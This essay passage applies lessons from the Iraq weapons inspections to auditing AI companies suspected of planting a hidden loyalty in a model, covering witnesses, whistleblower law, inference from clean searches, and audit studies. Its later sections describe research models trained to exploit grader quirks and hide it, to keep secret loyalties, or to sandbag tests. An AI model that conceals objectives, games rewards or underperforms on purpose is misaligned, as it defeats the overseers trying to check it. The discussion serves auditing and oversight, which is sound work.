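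Some audio recordings of interviews were unintelligible, and some of the video was almost useless. When inspectors compared notes after an interview, they found they had understood the same answers very differently. An apparent contradiction between two witnesses could therefore be a lie, an interpreter's slip or a mistake in the notes. UNMOVIC warns that inspectors tended to treat interviews like court testimony and to pick apart badly phrased or translated remarks.

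Answering questions could also endanger the scientists. Government officials, known as minders, often sat in on interviews, and a scientist who made a mistake or embarrassed the government might be punished. Inspectors therefore had to phrase their questions carefully.

The interviews were most useful for finding out what records Iraq had kept. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 20 November 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) reports that staff who had worked on the nerve agent VX confirmed that production records from 1990 had existed, although Iraq had supplied none later than May 1988. It also cites an accounting officer who said he had handed over a complete set of missile inventories. At least two of the volumes, covering the period when Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its missile propellants, never reached UNSCOM. These people were describing paperwork from their own jobs, which was safer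 for them than discussing hidden weapons and easier for the inspectors to check.

### The dispute over private interviews

In November 2002 the Security Council gave UNMOVIC the right to interview Iraqis without minders, including abroad. UNMOVIC asked 28 people to private interviews in Baghdad, and at first none agreed, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* describes one who arrived at a hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on a witness in the room.

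On 20 January Iraq promised to "encourage" people to accept private interviews. Just before the next round of talks, in February, three people who had refused changed their minds. The timing suggests the government was deciding who would talk. Reuters reported on 18 February that their interviews were still the only private ones held without a tape recorder. The inspectors had requested 54 private interviews and held 14 by the time they left in March.

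Some scientists may have wanted a witness or a tape for their own safety, so they could prove to the security services that they had given nothing away, which they couldn't do after a private interview. Hans Blix told the Security Council in March that it was hard to rule out undue influence inside Iraq and that he would soon request interviews abroad, PBS reported. The inspectors left before any took place. Even with interviews abroad, relatives who stayed behind would still have been in danger.

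The anthrax case shows how hard it was to interpret a scientist's silence. In January 2003, Blix (2003) reported strong indications that Iraq had made more anthrax than it had declared, and he was right. Iraq later named people who had destroyed some of it, but the inspectors had to leave before interviewing them.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group learned that in 1991 the staff of Rihab Taha, a leading biological weapons scientist, had dumped deactivated anthrax within sight of Saddam's palace at Radwaniyah. Special Republican Guard barracks surrounded the site. The staff kept the dumping from the UN mainly because they were afraid of what the regime would do if it found out. The Washington Times (2005) reports that Taha and other officials spent years denying that the missing anthrax had ever existed.

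The inspectors were right to suspect that the scientists were lying about the anthrax. But the scientists were hiding its disposal rather than a stockpile, because the disposal could have got them killed. They might not have admitted this even in a private interview in Baghdad, since Saddam could have learned what they told the UN. Blix (2003), in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*, acknowledged that the nature of the regime put the credibility of every interview in doubt.

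### Three tests for testimony

These cases suggest asking whether a witness saw the events in person, whether the account includes details that somebody else can check, and whether any support for it comes from a source that learned the facts separately.

| Claim | Did the source see it? | What could others check? | Was there independent support? | Was it true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamel: the weapons are gone | Partly; he said he had ordered the chemical weapons destroyed | Some destruction sites | Little; Iraq's government agreed but had its own motives | Yes |
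| Hamza: Iraq is close to a bomb in 2002 | No; he left in 1994 | Nuclear sites | None from the inspections | No |
| 1995 letters: the nuclear program has restarted | Unknown | Names, terms and layout | No; the second set had the same origin | No |
| Curveball: Iraq has mobile factories | Disputed | A path that a wall blocked | Three reports, at least two of them unreliable | No |

Kamel's row shows that a claim with weak support can still be true. The tests help an investigator decide how much to rely on a claim before anyone knows whether it is true.

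A short calculation shows why independence matters so much. An investigator can update the odds that an accusation is true like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing this if it is true ÷ chance of hearing it if it is false)

Suppose an investigator puts the odds that a company gave its model a hidden loyalty at 1 to 20, and a former employee then says that it did. If a person in that position is five times as likely to say so when it is true than when it is false, the odds rise to 5 to 20, a probability of 20 percent. Two more equally reliable witnesses who found out separately would raise the odds to 125 to 20, or about 86 percent. If those two had only heard the story from the first, the probability would still be 20 percent, because all three accounts would come from one witness, as Curveball's 100 reports did.

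A large reward or a grudge makes a false accusation more likely. If a witness would make the same accusation whether or not it was true, the testimony adds no evidence.

Investigators checking a leaked company document could no longer rely on the kinds of mistakes that exposed the 1995 letters as forgeries, because an AI system could imitate a company's layout, jargon and job titles from a few genuine messages. It would be safer to look for a second copy of the document at the messaging provider or on another recipient's device.

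### Who would know about a hidden loyalty?

| Person | What they might know | What might keep them silent |
|---|---|---|
| Executive who gave the order | Everything | Loss of job and possible prosecution |
| Engineer who prepared the examples | What the examples said and who asked for them | Shared guilt; valuable shares |
| Colleague who reviewed the data or code | That something looked odd | An innocent explanation; fear for a career |
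| Security employee | That somebody deleted or replaced a file | Executives who control the department |
| Outside data contractor | What the company ordered | A confidentiality clause; an important customer |

People who saw only a small part of the plan may be the best witnesses, because they have little to confess. Like the Iraqi accounting officer, a security employee could describe routine work without accusing anyone.

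*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists whistleblower programs and staff interviews among the simplest ways to check on AI developers, since neither needs new technology. But it rates their effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of speaking up in a given year, then:

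chance that at least one speaks = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person has a 5 percent chance (*p*) of revealing a secret within a year, a secret shared by 50 people has a 92 percent chance of coming out in that time, and one shared by four people has about a 19 percent chance. The chance for four is probably lower, because a careful executive would choose the four most loyal people.

Employees can also lose a lot of money by speaking. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit papers let it cancel the vested equity of departing staff who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Employees who speak also risk their careers. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development, so whoever is hiring for a whistleblower's next job may well know the accused executive.

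Company leaders may also be able to use calendars, door records and messages to work out who talked. Investigators could make this harder by interviewing everyone on a team for the same length of time, away from the office. Each employee should be able to bring a lawyer, but not the company's lawyer, who would represent the company's interests and could report back to leaders much as Iraq's minders did.

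Scher suggests that at least five employees in different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden work is going on. If the concern is a hidden loyalty, the signatories should include people who handle post-training data and access records, since five employees who know nothing could all sign honestly. Scher also lists polygraphs. The CIA requires them for all its personnel, although scientists have not established that polygraphs screen people reliably.

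### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, has given some AI staff specific whistleblower protection. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish covered employees for reporting certain dangers or violations of the act, or use a contract to prevent such reports. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, and must not share a report with an executive accused in it.

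The law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not protect an engineer who merely notices a strange dataset. The danger they report must also come from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that secretly favored the business of the developer's chief executive might not qualify. Older California law protects employees more generally when they report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but a hidden loyalty would then have to break some other law.

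The European Union's AI Act extends a 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The directive also protects contractors and former staff, and in some circumstances people who go to the press. A witness would still need reasonable grounds to think the hidden loyalty broke one of the act's rules.

None of these laws pays a whistleblower for lost shares. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission as a model for doing so. It gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Its program covers violations of securities law, so it would help only if the company had also deceived investors. Rewards can attract fabricators like Curveball as well as honest witnesses, so investigators should pay only after other evidence confirms the account.

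### Fewer witnesses, more logs

AI systems now write most of the code at leading developers and can write training examples and start training runs. An executive who once needed ten people to plant a loyalty might now need two. At the 5 percent rate used above, the chance that somebody speaks within a year would fall from 40 percent to about 10 percent.

An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, usually leaves detailed logs, which can contain the instructions it received, the files it opened and the commands it ran. If somebody told an agent to write 10,000 examples that favored the chief executive, the log could contain the order, whereas human conspirators might give such an order only in conversation. Investigators could read these logs without putting a witness at risk, and Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than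 monitoring people.

But the company controls these logs and can delete them unless an outside party receives copies. A careful conspirator could also split the work so that no single instruction revealed its purpose. Investigators would probably need AI to search millions of entries, and they should not use the company's own model, which might overlook the evidence if it had a hidden loyalty. An executive could avoid the logs altogether by generating the examples on a private computer with a freely downloadable model. The best remaining witness might then be whoever added the file to the training data, and that person might not know what was in it.

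## Can a party that once lied ever be cleared?

Inspectors can clear a party that has lied to them, but seldom by searching alone. By the end of 1995, most of what Iraq said about its weapons was true, but it never proved this. It had destroyed the evidence that would have supported its account, and after years of false declarations few people believed it. A company suspected of giving a model a hidden loyalty could end up in the same position. In experiments, auditors have found hidden objectives that researchers planted in models, especially when the auditors could examine the training data. But a clean audit means little unless the auditors know how often their methods find a hidden objective when there is one.

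### The open questions

In January 1999, a few weeks after its inspectors left Iraq, UNSCOM sent the Security Council a list of "priority issues". The list concentrated on weapons UNSCOM could not account for and set aside research and production capacity. UNSCOM reasoned that the other gaps would matter less if Iraq could resolve the priority issues, but "would point to more ominous explanations" if it could not.

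Some of the issues concerned missiles. Inspectors had found no remains of about 50 conventional warheads that Iraq said it had destroyed, and no trace of seven Iraqi-built missiles mentioned in an Iraqi list. They also had no inventory for the destruction of more than 500 tonnes of fuel that only the banned missiles used. UNSCOM treated the whole biological program as unresolved.

The best-known chemical item was 550 mustard gas shells that Iraq said it had lost. Iraq argued that they no longer mattered because the gas would have decayed long ago. In April 1998 UNSCOM tested mustard shells recovered elsewhere and found that their contents were still 94 to 97 percent pure.

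The list was longer four years later, when UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (6 March 2003) sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups. UNMOVIC explained that questions stayed open because convincing evidence was lacking or, "in a few cases", because evidence conflicted with Iraq's account. Most of the list therefore recorded what Iraq had failed to prove rather than signs that it was lying.

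That difference was easy to lose once the gaps were added up, because the totals sound like a stockpile. *Disarming Iraq* (Conetta, 2003) added them up a month after the invasion began. The totals included about 17,900 empty chemical and biological munitions and 650 filled ones, about 1.5 tonnes of the nerve agent VX, and possibly 7,000 extra liters of anthrax. Iraq said it had melted down 15,900 of the empty munitions. It had shown inspectors the ingots, but nobody can tell from an ingot how many munitions went into it.

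### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The Iraq Survey Group had about 1,600 people, a list of more than 500 suspected sites, and custody of many of the officials who knew the answers. Duelfer writes that its teams found no stockpiles at the sites they visited. Tips about hidden weapons almost never led to a discovery, and many were scams by people seeking a reward.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production (CIA, 2004). Priest and Pincus (2004) reported in the Washington Post that Charles Duelfer, who led the group, judged that Iraq's ability to make nuclear weapons had "progressively decayed" since 1991.

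| Open question | What investigators learned after the invasion | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| About 1.5 tonnes of VX | It had spoiled, and Iraq dumped it at its main chemical weapons plant | Secret destruction |
| About 55 tons of a VX ingredient | Iraq destroyed it near Samarra | Secret destruction |
| About 500 R-400 aerial bombs | Iraq destroyed its undeclared R-400s at airbases | Secret destruction |
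| About 6,000 chemical bombs | No such stock turned up | Probably incomplete records |
| Undeclared anthrax | Staff had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces | The scientists' fear of Saddam |
| 550 mustard shells | Still unresolved | Unknown |

According to Conetta, Iraq said that the air force document behind the discrepancy over the 6,000 bombs left out the records of three airbases. This mundane explanation was probably correct.

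Much of the rest depends on a single witness, Mahmud Faraj Bilal, the scientist who supervised the destruction of the chemical weapons. He gave the Iraq Survey Group most of its account, including what appears in the first two rows of the table. The group acknowledged this as a weakness in its analysis, although other people and earlier UN excavations supported parts of what he said.

Bilal also described 10 tons of an ingredient for mustard gas that Iraq had stored in the city of Samarra, never declared, and left off every list. When the order came to destroy everything, nobody remembered this stock until a month after the rest of the chemicals were gone. Although the government was trying to get rid of all its weapons, an honest declaration made before then would have been false.

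The UN had accepted wrong answers to some questions it considered settled. Inspectors had accepted Iraq's account of its chemical R-400 bombs, for example. But according to several of the Iraq Survey Group's sources, Iraqi forces had dropped a few of them on Shia rebels in March 1991, which Iraq had strong reasons to leave out of its account.

Iraq had also kept some things on purpose. Before the first inspectors arrived, it removed 197 pieces of glass equipment from its main chemical weapons plant and moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. Its intelligence service ran secret laboratories for poisons from 1991 to 2003, tested substances on people, and never told the UN. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that these laboratories made chemical weapons, but looters or officials had emptied many of them before the Group could examine them.

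Old weapons kept appearing too. The group recovered dozens of chemical munitions in 2004, including a sarin shell that insurgents had tried to use as a bomb. US forces found almost 5,000 more between 2004 and 2011. The munitions dated from the 1980s, and the group judged that those it had seen were left over from before the 1991 war. Even with complete honesty, Iraq could not have met a standard that required nothing to remain anywhere.

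### Who had to prove what

In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either show that it still had banned items or declare that it had complied. UNSCOM refused. The Security Council had required Iraq to disclose and UNSCOM to verify, and UNSCOM argued that reversing these roles would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information.

A party that holds the records should have to produce them. But once it has destroyed them, it can't meet that demand, whether it is guilty or innocent. In its later review, UNMOVIC said that proving a negative is in many cases a "mission impossible" and warned that it leads to "unending inspections".

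Conetta doubted that Iraq could ever have produced accounts as complete as the inspectors wanted. He pointed out that the Pentagon, in peacetime, could not trace about $1 trillion in bookkeeping entries at the end of 2002 and had lost track of 1.2 million protective suits. Iraq had been through two wars and a decade of sanctions. The comparison is a little generous to Iraq, because it had deliberately burned many of its records, but it shows how many gaps an inspector should expect from an organization with nothing to hide.

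UNMOVIC tried to make Iraq's task finite by suggesting how Iraq could settle each of the 29 groups of questions. It did this partly to protect Iraq from inspectors who might keep "moving the goalposts". It admitted that describing a problem was usually easier than listing every way to solve it.

A well-chosen request can make up for missing evidence. UNSCOM could not count Iraq's R-400 bombs because explosions had left them in too many pieces. Each bomb needed a parachute tail section, so UNSCOM asked what had happened to the tail sections in order to work out the most bombs Iraq could have made. Iraq supplied the information, and only an on-site check remained when the inspections ended.

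### Why Iraq still looked guilty

Iraq faced the "cheater's dilemma" that Braut-Hegghammer describes, in which neither confession nor denial was likely to end the sanctions. This dilemma explains much of Iraq's behavior. A confession proved that the previous declaration had been false and gave inspectors a reason to doubt the new one.

The leaders also had trouble controlling their own staff. Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, but Braut-Hegghammer notes that officials kept acting as if they had something to hide. Some did, like the scientists who had dumped the anthrax. An inspector who saw an official lying could not easily tell whose secret the official was protecting.

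Another explanation is that Saddam feared for his own safety, since by the late 1990s UNSCOM was searching the units that guarded him. His fear had some basis. When US and British forces bombed Iraq in December 1998, 16 of the many sites they struck were linked to banned weapons, according to the CIA's *Iraq* (1999), a joint intelligence report. Other targets included the security units around Saddam.

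Saddam's concern for his own safety seems to explain Iraq's behavior in the late 1990s better than the theory many people preferred after the invasion, that he wanted his enemies, above all Iran, to suspect he still had weapons. Iraq kept saying officially that it had none, and the worst disputes were over security and presidential sites, as one would expect if he was protecting himself. He may well have seen some benefit in his enemies' doubt too.

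In 2006 the CIA reviewed why its analysts had missed all this. The review, extracts of which Time published, describes "clumsy but genuine Iraqi moves toward transparency" after Hussein Kamel defected. Analysts took these moves as further proof that Iraq could hide things. The review acknowledges that once a party has proved to be a good deceiver, that knowledge strongly influences how analysts interpret everything they see afterward.

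*A Classified CIA Mea Culpa on Iraq* (National Security Archive, 2012) reports the CIA's admission that analysts spent too little time on the possibility that Iraq had changed and that its statements by the end of 1995 were mostly accurate. Analysts also looked for weapons and gave less thought to what "a paranoid dictatorship" would most want to protect. They were often right that Iraq was deceiving them but wrong about its reasons.

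The analysts' mistake was to become more suspicious whichever way the evidence came out. Suppose an investigator is about to ask a suspect for documents. If receiving them would raise the investigator's estimate of guilt, a refusal has to lower it, because the current estimate must be an average of the estimates that would follow each response. Investigators can guard against this mistake by writing down, before they ask, which response would count in the suspect's favor.

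### How much the inspectors could have known

Many people now see the inspections as vindicated. The Conversation, for example, concludes that they showed disarmament "can be verified to a high degree of confidence", and cites the Iraq Survey Group's findings as confirmation.

Some arms control scholars reply that this gives the inspectors credit for knowledge they did not have in 2003. UNMOVIC had reported that it found no stockpiles, not that none existed, and its list of about 100 open questions was less than two weeks old when the inspectors left. The Iraq Survey Group could settle many of those questions because it could interrogate ministers and read the government's files. But The Washington Times (2004) quotes Duelfer as saying that even this group could not "definitively say" whether weapons materials had left Iraq before the war.

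The critics are right about what the inspectors could claim. A correct prediction is not verification, and a future inspector who relied on the favorable account might promise too much. Large enrichment plants are hard to hide, and the nuclear inspectors had found no sign of one, so they had a stronger case than their colleagues.

But the governments that were sure Iraq had weapons had far weaker grounds. In February 1999 the CIA and other US agencies judged that Iraq "probably retains" a small hidden force of Scud-type missiles, although UNSCOM had accounted for all but two of those Iraq had imported. Nobody found such a force. According to another review the CIA published, prewar analysis relied heavily on information from before late 1998 and on old, untested assumptions. In March 2003 the honest position was that Iraq probably had no large arsenal, but that nobody could be certain.

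Conetta argued that certainty was unnecessary. More than 2,000 inspections had found no large hidden stores, any old chemical agents might be decaying, and Iraq could not test weapons or train with them while inspectors were in the country. Monitoring could have continued at modest cost. UNMOVIC similarly thought that stronger monitoring might provide some of the missing confidence when a question about the past could not be answered.

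### What a clean search is worth

The value of a search that finds nothing depends on how likely it was to find something. Let *d* be the chance that one search would discover a hoard if there was one. If a search never finds a hoard that isn't there, then after *n* clean searches:

new odds = old odds × (1 − *d*)ⁿ

Suppose an inspector starts with even odds that a hoard exists, and five searches find nothing. If each search had a 30 percent chance of finding a real hoard, the odds fall to 0.7⁵, or about 0.17 to 1, a probability of 14 percent. If each search had only a 5 percent chance, the odds fall to 0.95⁵, or about 0.77 to 1, and the probability is still 44 percent.

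| Clean searches | Probability of a hoard if *d* is 30 percent | Probability of a hoard if *d* is 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 1 | 41 percent | 49 percent |
| 5 | 14 percent | 44 percent |
| 20 | 0.1 percent | 26 percent |

It would take 35 of the weaker searches to match five of the stronger ones. The initial belief also matters. Somebody who began 90 percent sure that the hoard existed would still be 60 percent sure after five clean searches of the stronger kind. Two honest people could therefore read the same inspection reports in early 2003 and disagree.

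The formula assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the chance that the next search will fail. This assumption doesn't hold for a skilled concealer. Suppose that 30 percent of those who hide a hoard are so careless that any search would find it, and the other 70 percent are so careful that no search of this kind would. Taken alone, each search still has a 30 percent chance of finding a hoard that exists. But if the first search fails, either the concealer is careful or there is no hoard, and every later search will fail too. The probability that a hoard exists drops to 41 percent after the first search and stays there after any number of further searches.

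The same problem affects Conetta's 2,000 inspections. If each had an independent 0.5% chance of finding an existing hoard, finding nothing in all of them would have reduced even odds that one existed to about 1 in 23,000. Nobody believed the odds were that low, and they were right not to, because many of the visits were to the same factories. Inspectors learn more by searching in a different way than by repeating the last search.

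### Auditing models with planted objectives

Auditors looking for a hidden loyalty need to know their own *d*. Researchers can estimate it by planting an objective in a model and asking other people to find it.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which was done at Anthropic. The researchers trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated graders used in training, even if its answers became worse. They gave the model 52 fictional quirks of these graders to exploit. One was that the graders scored recipes higher for including chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. The researchers also trained the model not to reveal what it was doing.

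Four teams who did not know the model's objective had three days to find it. Three of them could study the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

Some of the successful teams examined the model's internal activity with sparse autoencoders, which break it into parts that people can often interpret. Teams also searched the training data, which contained invented documents describing the quirks, so finding those documents gave them much of the answer. This is encouraging for an auditor who has the real data, but less so if a suspect company chooses what to hand over.

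The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and every team knew there was something to find. It included no innocent model, so it could not show how often auditors would falsely accuse one.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken and colleagues (2025) then gave the same problem to AI agents. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations, the rate rose to 42 percent, evidently because the separate agents had noticed different clues.

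For *AuditBench*, a larger test in 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and would not confess to it if asked. An AI investigator tried to identify the behaviors using different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools for questioning the model from outside in many different ways. Its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behavior.

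Access is only useful to an investigator who knows what to do with it, so this does not contradict the 2025 experiment, in which only the team limited to messages failed. Human experts with the training data could follow a clue from the model's internals to a document. An AI investigator may have the same tools and still fail to draw the right conclusion from them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) deals with the risk of accusing an innocent model. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. One team prepared five models, only some of which were sandbagging, and another team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. The most effective method was to give a model a little extra training on the task, which consistently brought out the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. But it sometimes improved the innocent models too, so a sudden improvement did not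 prove that a model had been sandbagging.

None of these experiments reproduces a loyalty that a company's own leaders tried to hide. Lamerton and Roger's experiment probably comes closest, and its outside auditors mostly missed a narrow loyalty.

### Reading a clean audit

The formula used for the searches in Iraq also applies to these results. If the chance that the model has a hidden objective starts at 50 percent, a clean result from an auditor who succeeds 13 percent of the time lowers it to 47 percent. A clean result from an auditor with a 42 percent success rate lowers it to 37 percent. If auditors with full access succeeded 90 percent of the time, a clean result from one of them would lower it to 9 percent.

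These figures apply only to objectives like the ones in the tests. An auditor who is good at finding a loyalty that affects ordinary conversations may have almost no chance of finding one that appears in a single rare situation. A useful report would therefore give separate estimates, for example a high chance of detecting a broad loyalty to the chief executive and a low chance of detecting a narrow one, rather than say only that the auditor found nothing.

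Several audits of the same model are unlikely to be independent. If four teams use similar tools and one misses a hidden loyalty, the others probably will too. After one good audit of the model's behavior, it would be better to spend the money on checking the training data against an outside log, or on rerunning part of the training.

A positive result needs the same care. Suppose the odds of a hidden loyalty are 1 to 20, and a test flags 90 percent of disloyal models and 10 percent of innocent ones. A disloyal model is nine times as likely to be flagged, so a flag raises the odds to 9 to 20, which means a flagged model has a 31 percent chance of being disloyal. The auditors should then look for training examples that taught the model a hidden loyalty, because a suspicious score alone cannot show that anyone planted one.

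### What a company should do early

A company can help its auditors measure their accuracy before anyone makes an accusation. It could let an outside group plant harmless objectives in some copies of a model, then give the auditors both altered and unaltered copies without saying which are which. The results would show how often the auditors find a planted objective and how often they raise a false alarm on an unaltered copy. The company should repeat the test with each new model, since methods that work on one may fail on the next.

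The company also needs to keep the evidence that would answer the obvious questions.

| Question | What would settle it | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone change the data after review? | Files that match the checksums in an outside log | Every version of the dataset |
| Did the declared data produce this model? | A rerun of part of the training | Checkpoints, code and settings |
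| What was in a file that no longer exists? | A record made before the deletion | An outsider's notes and the file's checksum |
| Is this the model that customers use? | A checksum of the model in use | The checksum of the model that auditors examined |

Iraq got the third row most wrong. Companies have to delete some data, such as when a customer withdraws consent or a contract requires it. They could invite an outsider to examine sensitive training files before deleting them, and to record what the files contained and why they had to be deleted. This would be a modest version of the supervised destruction that the Security Council ordered in 1991.

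The company and its auditors should agree in advance on what would close each question, as UNMOVIC tried to do for Iraq. Otherwise the auditors can always think of another document to request. The company should bear the burden of proof only for records it knew it had to keep. Suspicion is fair if it loses one of those, but the absence of a record that no reasonable company would have saved should count for very little.

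Employees need a safe way to admit minor wrongdoing. An engineer who used customers' data without permission might delete the evidence as an audit begins, making an innocent chief executive look guilty. A short period in which staff can report such things without losing their jobs would prevent some false trails like those that confused inspectors in Iraq. This amnesty should not cover anyone who helped plant a loyalty and kept quiet about it.

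A company that has already lied should tell the whole truth at once, preferably before anyone discovers the lie. UNMOVIC contrasts Iraq with South Africa and Libya, which admitted their past programs and invited inspectors in. A confession makes a party easier to believe, but somebody still has to check it. Inspectors accepted both countries' declarations, yet in 2011 a new Libyan government declared chemical weapons that Muammar Qaddafi's government had left out.

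If the records are gone, the company may never be able to show what happened to the suspect model, but it can still replace the model. Developers could go back to a checkpoint from before the suspicious period and repeat the post-training while auditors watch, using data the auditors have examined. This would cost far less than training a new model from scratch. It would work only if the loyalty entered after that checkpoint, and it would not reveal who was responsible. But customers could use the new model even if the dispute about the old one is never settled.

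## Who stood behind the inspectors, and who would stand behind a company's auditor?

Iraq admitted inspectors because it was under UN sanctions and risked being bombed if it refused. As the sanctions weakened and the Security Council split, Iraq shut the inspectors out. UNSCOM never recovered, partly because of reports that American agencies had used it to spy. An auditor who suspected an AI company's leaders would have far less support. As of December 2026, no US law written for AI developers lets officials enter a company without notice or seize its records. The outside evaluators now work inside the leading companies by invitation.

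### Why Iraq let the inspectors in

Duelfer's *Coercive Disarmament in Iran* distinguishes Iraq's disarmament from arms control because Iraq never volunteered to disarm. Iraq had accepted a ceasefire rather than a peace treaty, so its opponents could resume military action if it broke the terms, and sometimes they did.

The threat of force and the oil embargo both depended on the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. UNMOVIC listed unity among the five as a prerequisite for inspections and expected the inspected party to exploit any split.

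The oil embargo was a weaker incentive than it looked. In *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, Hatt (2001), who spent about three years as a British commissioner of UNSCOM, thinks the end of sanctions was a good reward in theory but soon became irrelevant, because Iraq could earn only full relief or none. He would have lifted sanctions in stages, each tied to a specific step by Iraq.

The United States made the promise of sanctions relief even less believable. In March 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end once Iraq had met its weapons obligations. If Iraq's leaders believed her, they had little reason to disclose anything more, since the United States could veto any relief.

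Sanctions also hurt the government less over time. From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil through a UN-controlled account, mainly to pay for food and medicine. The Council later raised the limit on sales and then removed it. Hatt adds that some countries wanted to trade with Iraq, and that concern about ordinary Iraqis' suffering became widespread. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the permanent members openly disagreed by early 1999. The United States and Britain still wanted complete disarmament before any sanctions relief, while Russia, France and China wanted to lift the sanctions and rely on monitoring.

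### The collapse of 1998

The Council's split was visible by October 1997. When it voted to threaten a travel ban on Iraqi officials who obstructed inspections, five of its 15 members abstained, including France, Russia and China. Within a week Iraq announced that it would expel UNSCOM's American inspectors.

In early 1998 American and British forces gathered in the Gulf while Iraq refused to open its presidential sites. Kofi Annan's February agreement got the inspectors in, but Iraq also learned that it could negotiate the terms of an inspection with someone other than the inspectors.

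Iraq stopped disarmament inspections on 5 August but let monitoring continue. The Council condemned this unanimously in September and suspended its regular reviews of the sanctions. On 31 October Iraq stopped the monitoring as well. It backed down in mid-November, when American and British air strikes were about to begin, and the inspectors returned.

The inspectors stayed for a month. In December Richard Butler reported that Iraq was still obstructing them, and he withdrew them for their safety before the bombing began on 16 December. Iraq did not expel them in December, though it kept them out afterward. The media-criticism group FAIR has complained about a newspaper that repeatedly got this sequence wrong.

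| Date | Council vote | Pressure behind it | What Iraq did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1991 | 15–0 to demand unrestricted access | Full sanctions, soon after a war | Gave way in the car park standoff in September |
| October 1997 | 10–0, with five abstentions, to threaten a travel ban | A mild penalty | Ordered American inspectors out |
| March 1998 | 15–0 to endorse Annan's agreement | American and British forces in the Gulf | Opened the presidential sites |
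| September 1998 | 15–0 to condemn the August halt | No more sanctions reviews | Stopped monitoring too |
| November 2002 | 15–0 to strengthen inspections | The threat of an invasion | Admitted UNMOVIC |

Iraq gave way when the Council was united and backed by a credible threat of force. In September 1998 the Council voted unanimously but had no such threat behind it, and Iraq went further in its defiance. Five cases are too few to separate the effects of unity and force, but they suggest that a unanimous vote had little effect by itself.

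The threat of bombing also worked better than the bombing itself. After the strikes, Iraq had less to lose by refusing, and it admitted no UNSCOM or UNMOVIC inspectors for almost four years.

### Borrowed staff and equipment

UNSCOM depended on governments for nearly everything. It started without a formal budget, and its chairman spent much of his time asking for money. At first its money came from donations, matched by funds from Iraqi assets frozen in the United States. Governments lent it staff, vehicles and helicopters. The United States supplied satellite images and flew a U-2 spy plane in UN colors for it, free of charge.

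One government helped provide UNSCOM's encryption. UNMOVIC explains that the inspectors' priority was to keep Iraq from reading their messages. Protecting the messages from countries with the best codebreakers was less important, although some of those countries were helping UNSCOM.

From 1996, UNSCOM received 0.8 percent of the money from Iraq's oil sales. Iraq was therefore paying for its own inspections, but it couldn't use the money as leverage because the UN controlled the account. This funding made UNSCOM less dependent on individual governments.

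Borrowing staff from governments had advantages. Very few countries have people who know how to make chemical or biological weapons in bulk, and in the early years governments sent some of their best specialists. Later they tended to send less experienced people. Hatt expected borrowed intelligence analysts to stay in touch with their home agencies, which could bring in fresh information. He advised paying them from the inspectors' own budget if possible, so that they knew whom they worked for.

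### How American agencies used UNSCOM

On 6 January 1999 two American newspapers reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Gellman's *UNSCOM colluded with US* quoted an adviser to Annan as saying that the UN "cannot be party to an operation to overthrow one of its member-states". The same day, Annan's spokesman rejected what "so-called confidants" had told the press about Annan's beliefs (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM*, 1999).

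The reports eventually described two operations. UNSCOM had taken part in one, to learn how Iraq moved and hid forbidden items. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997 inspectors carried commercial equipment that recorded the coded radio messages of Saddam's closest security units. Couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis.

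UNSCOM did not get everything its own inspectors collected. In September 1996 Rolf Ekéus complained in a memo to the head of the CIA that three of these missions had taken place since January and UNSCOM had not seen the data. The US government later confirmed that it had installed listening equipment at UNSCOM's request. According to press reports, it gave Butler and Duelfer the parts about weapons and kept the rest.

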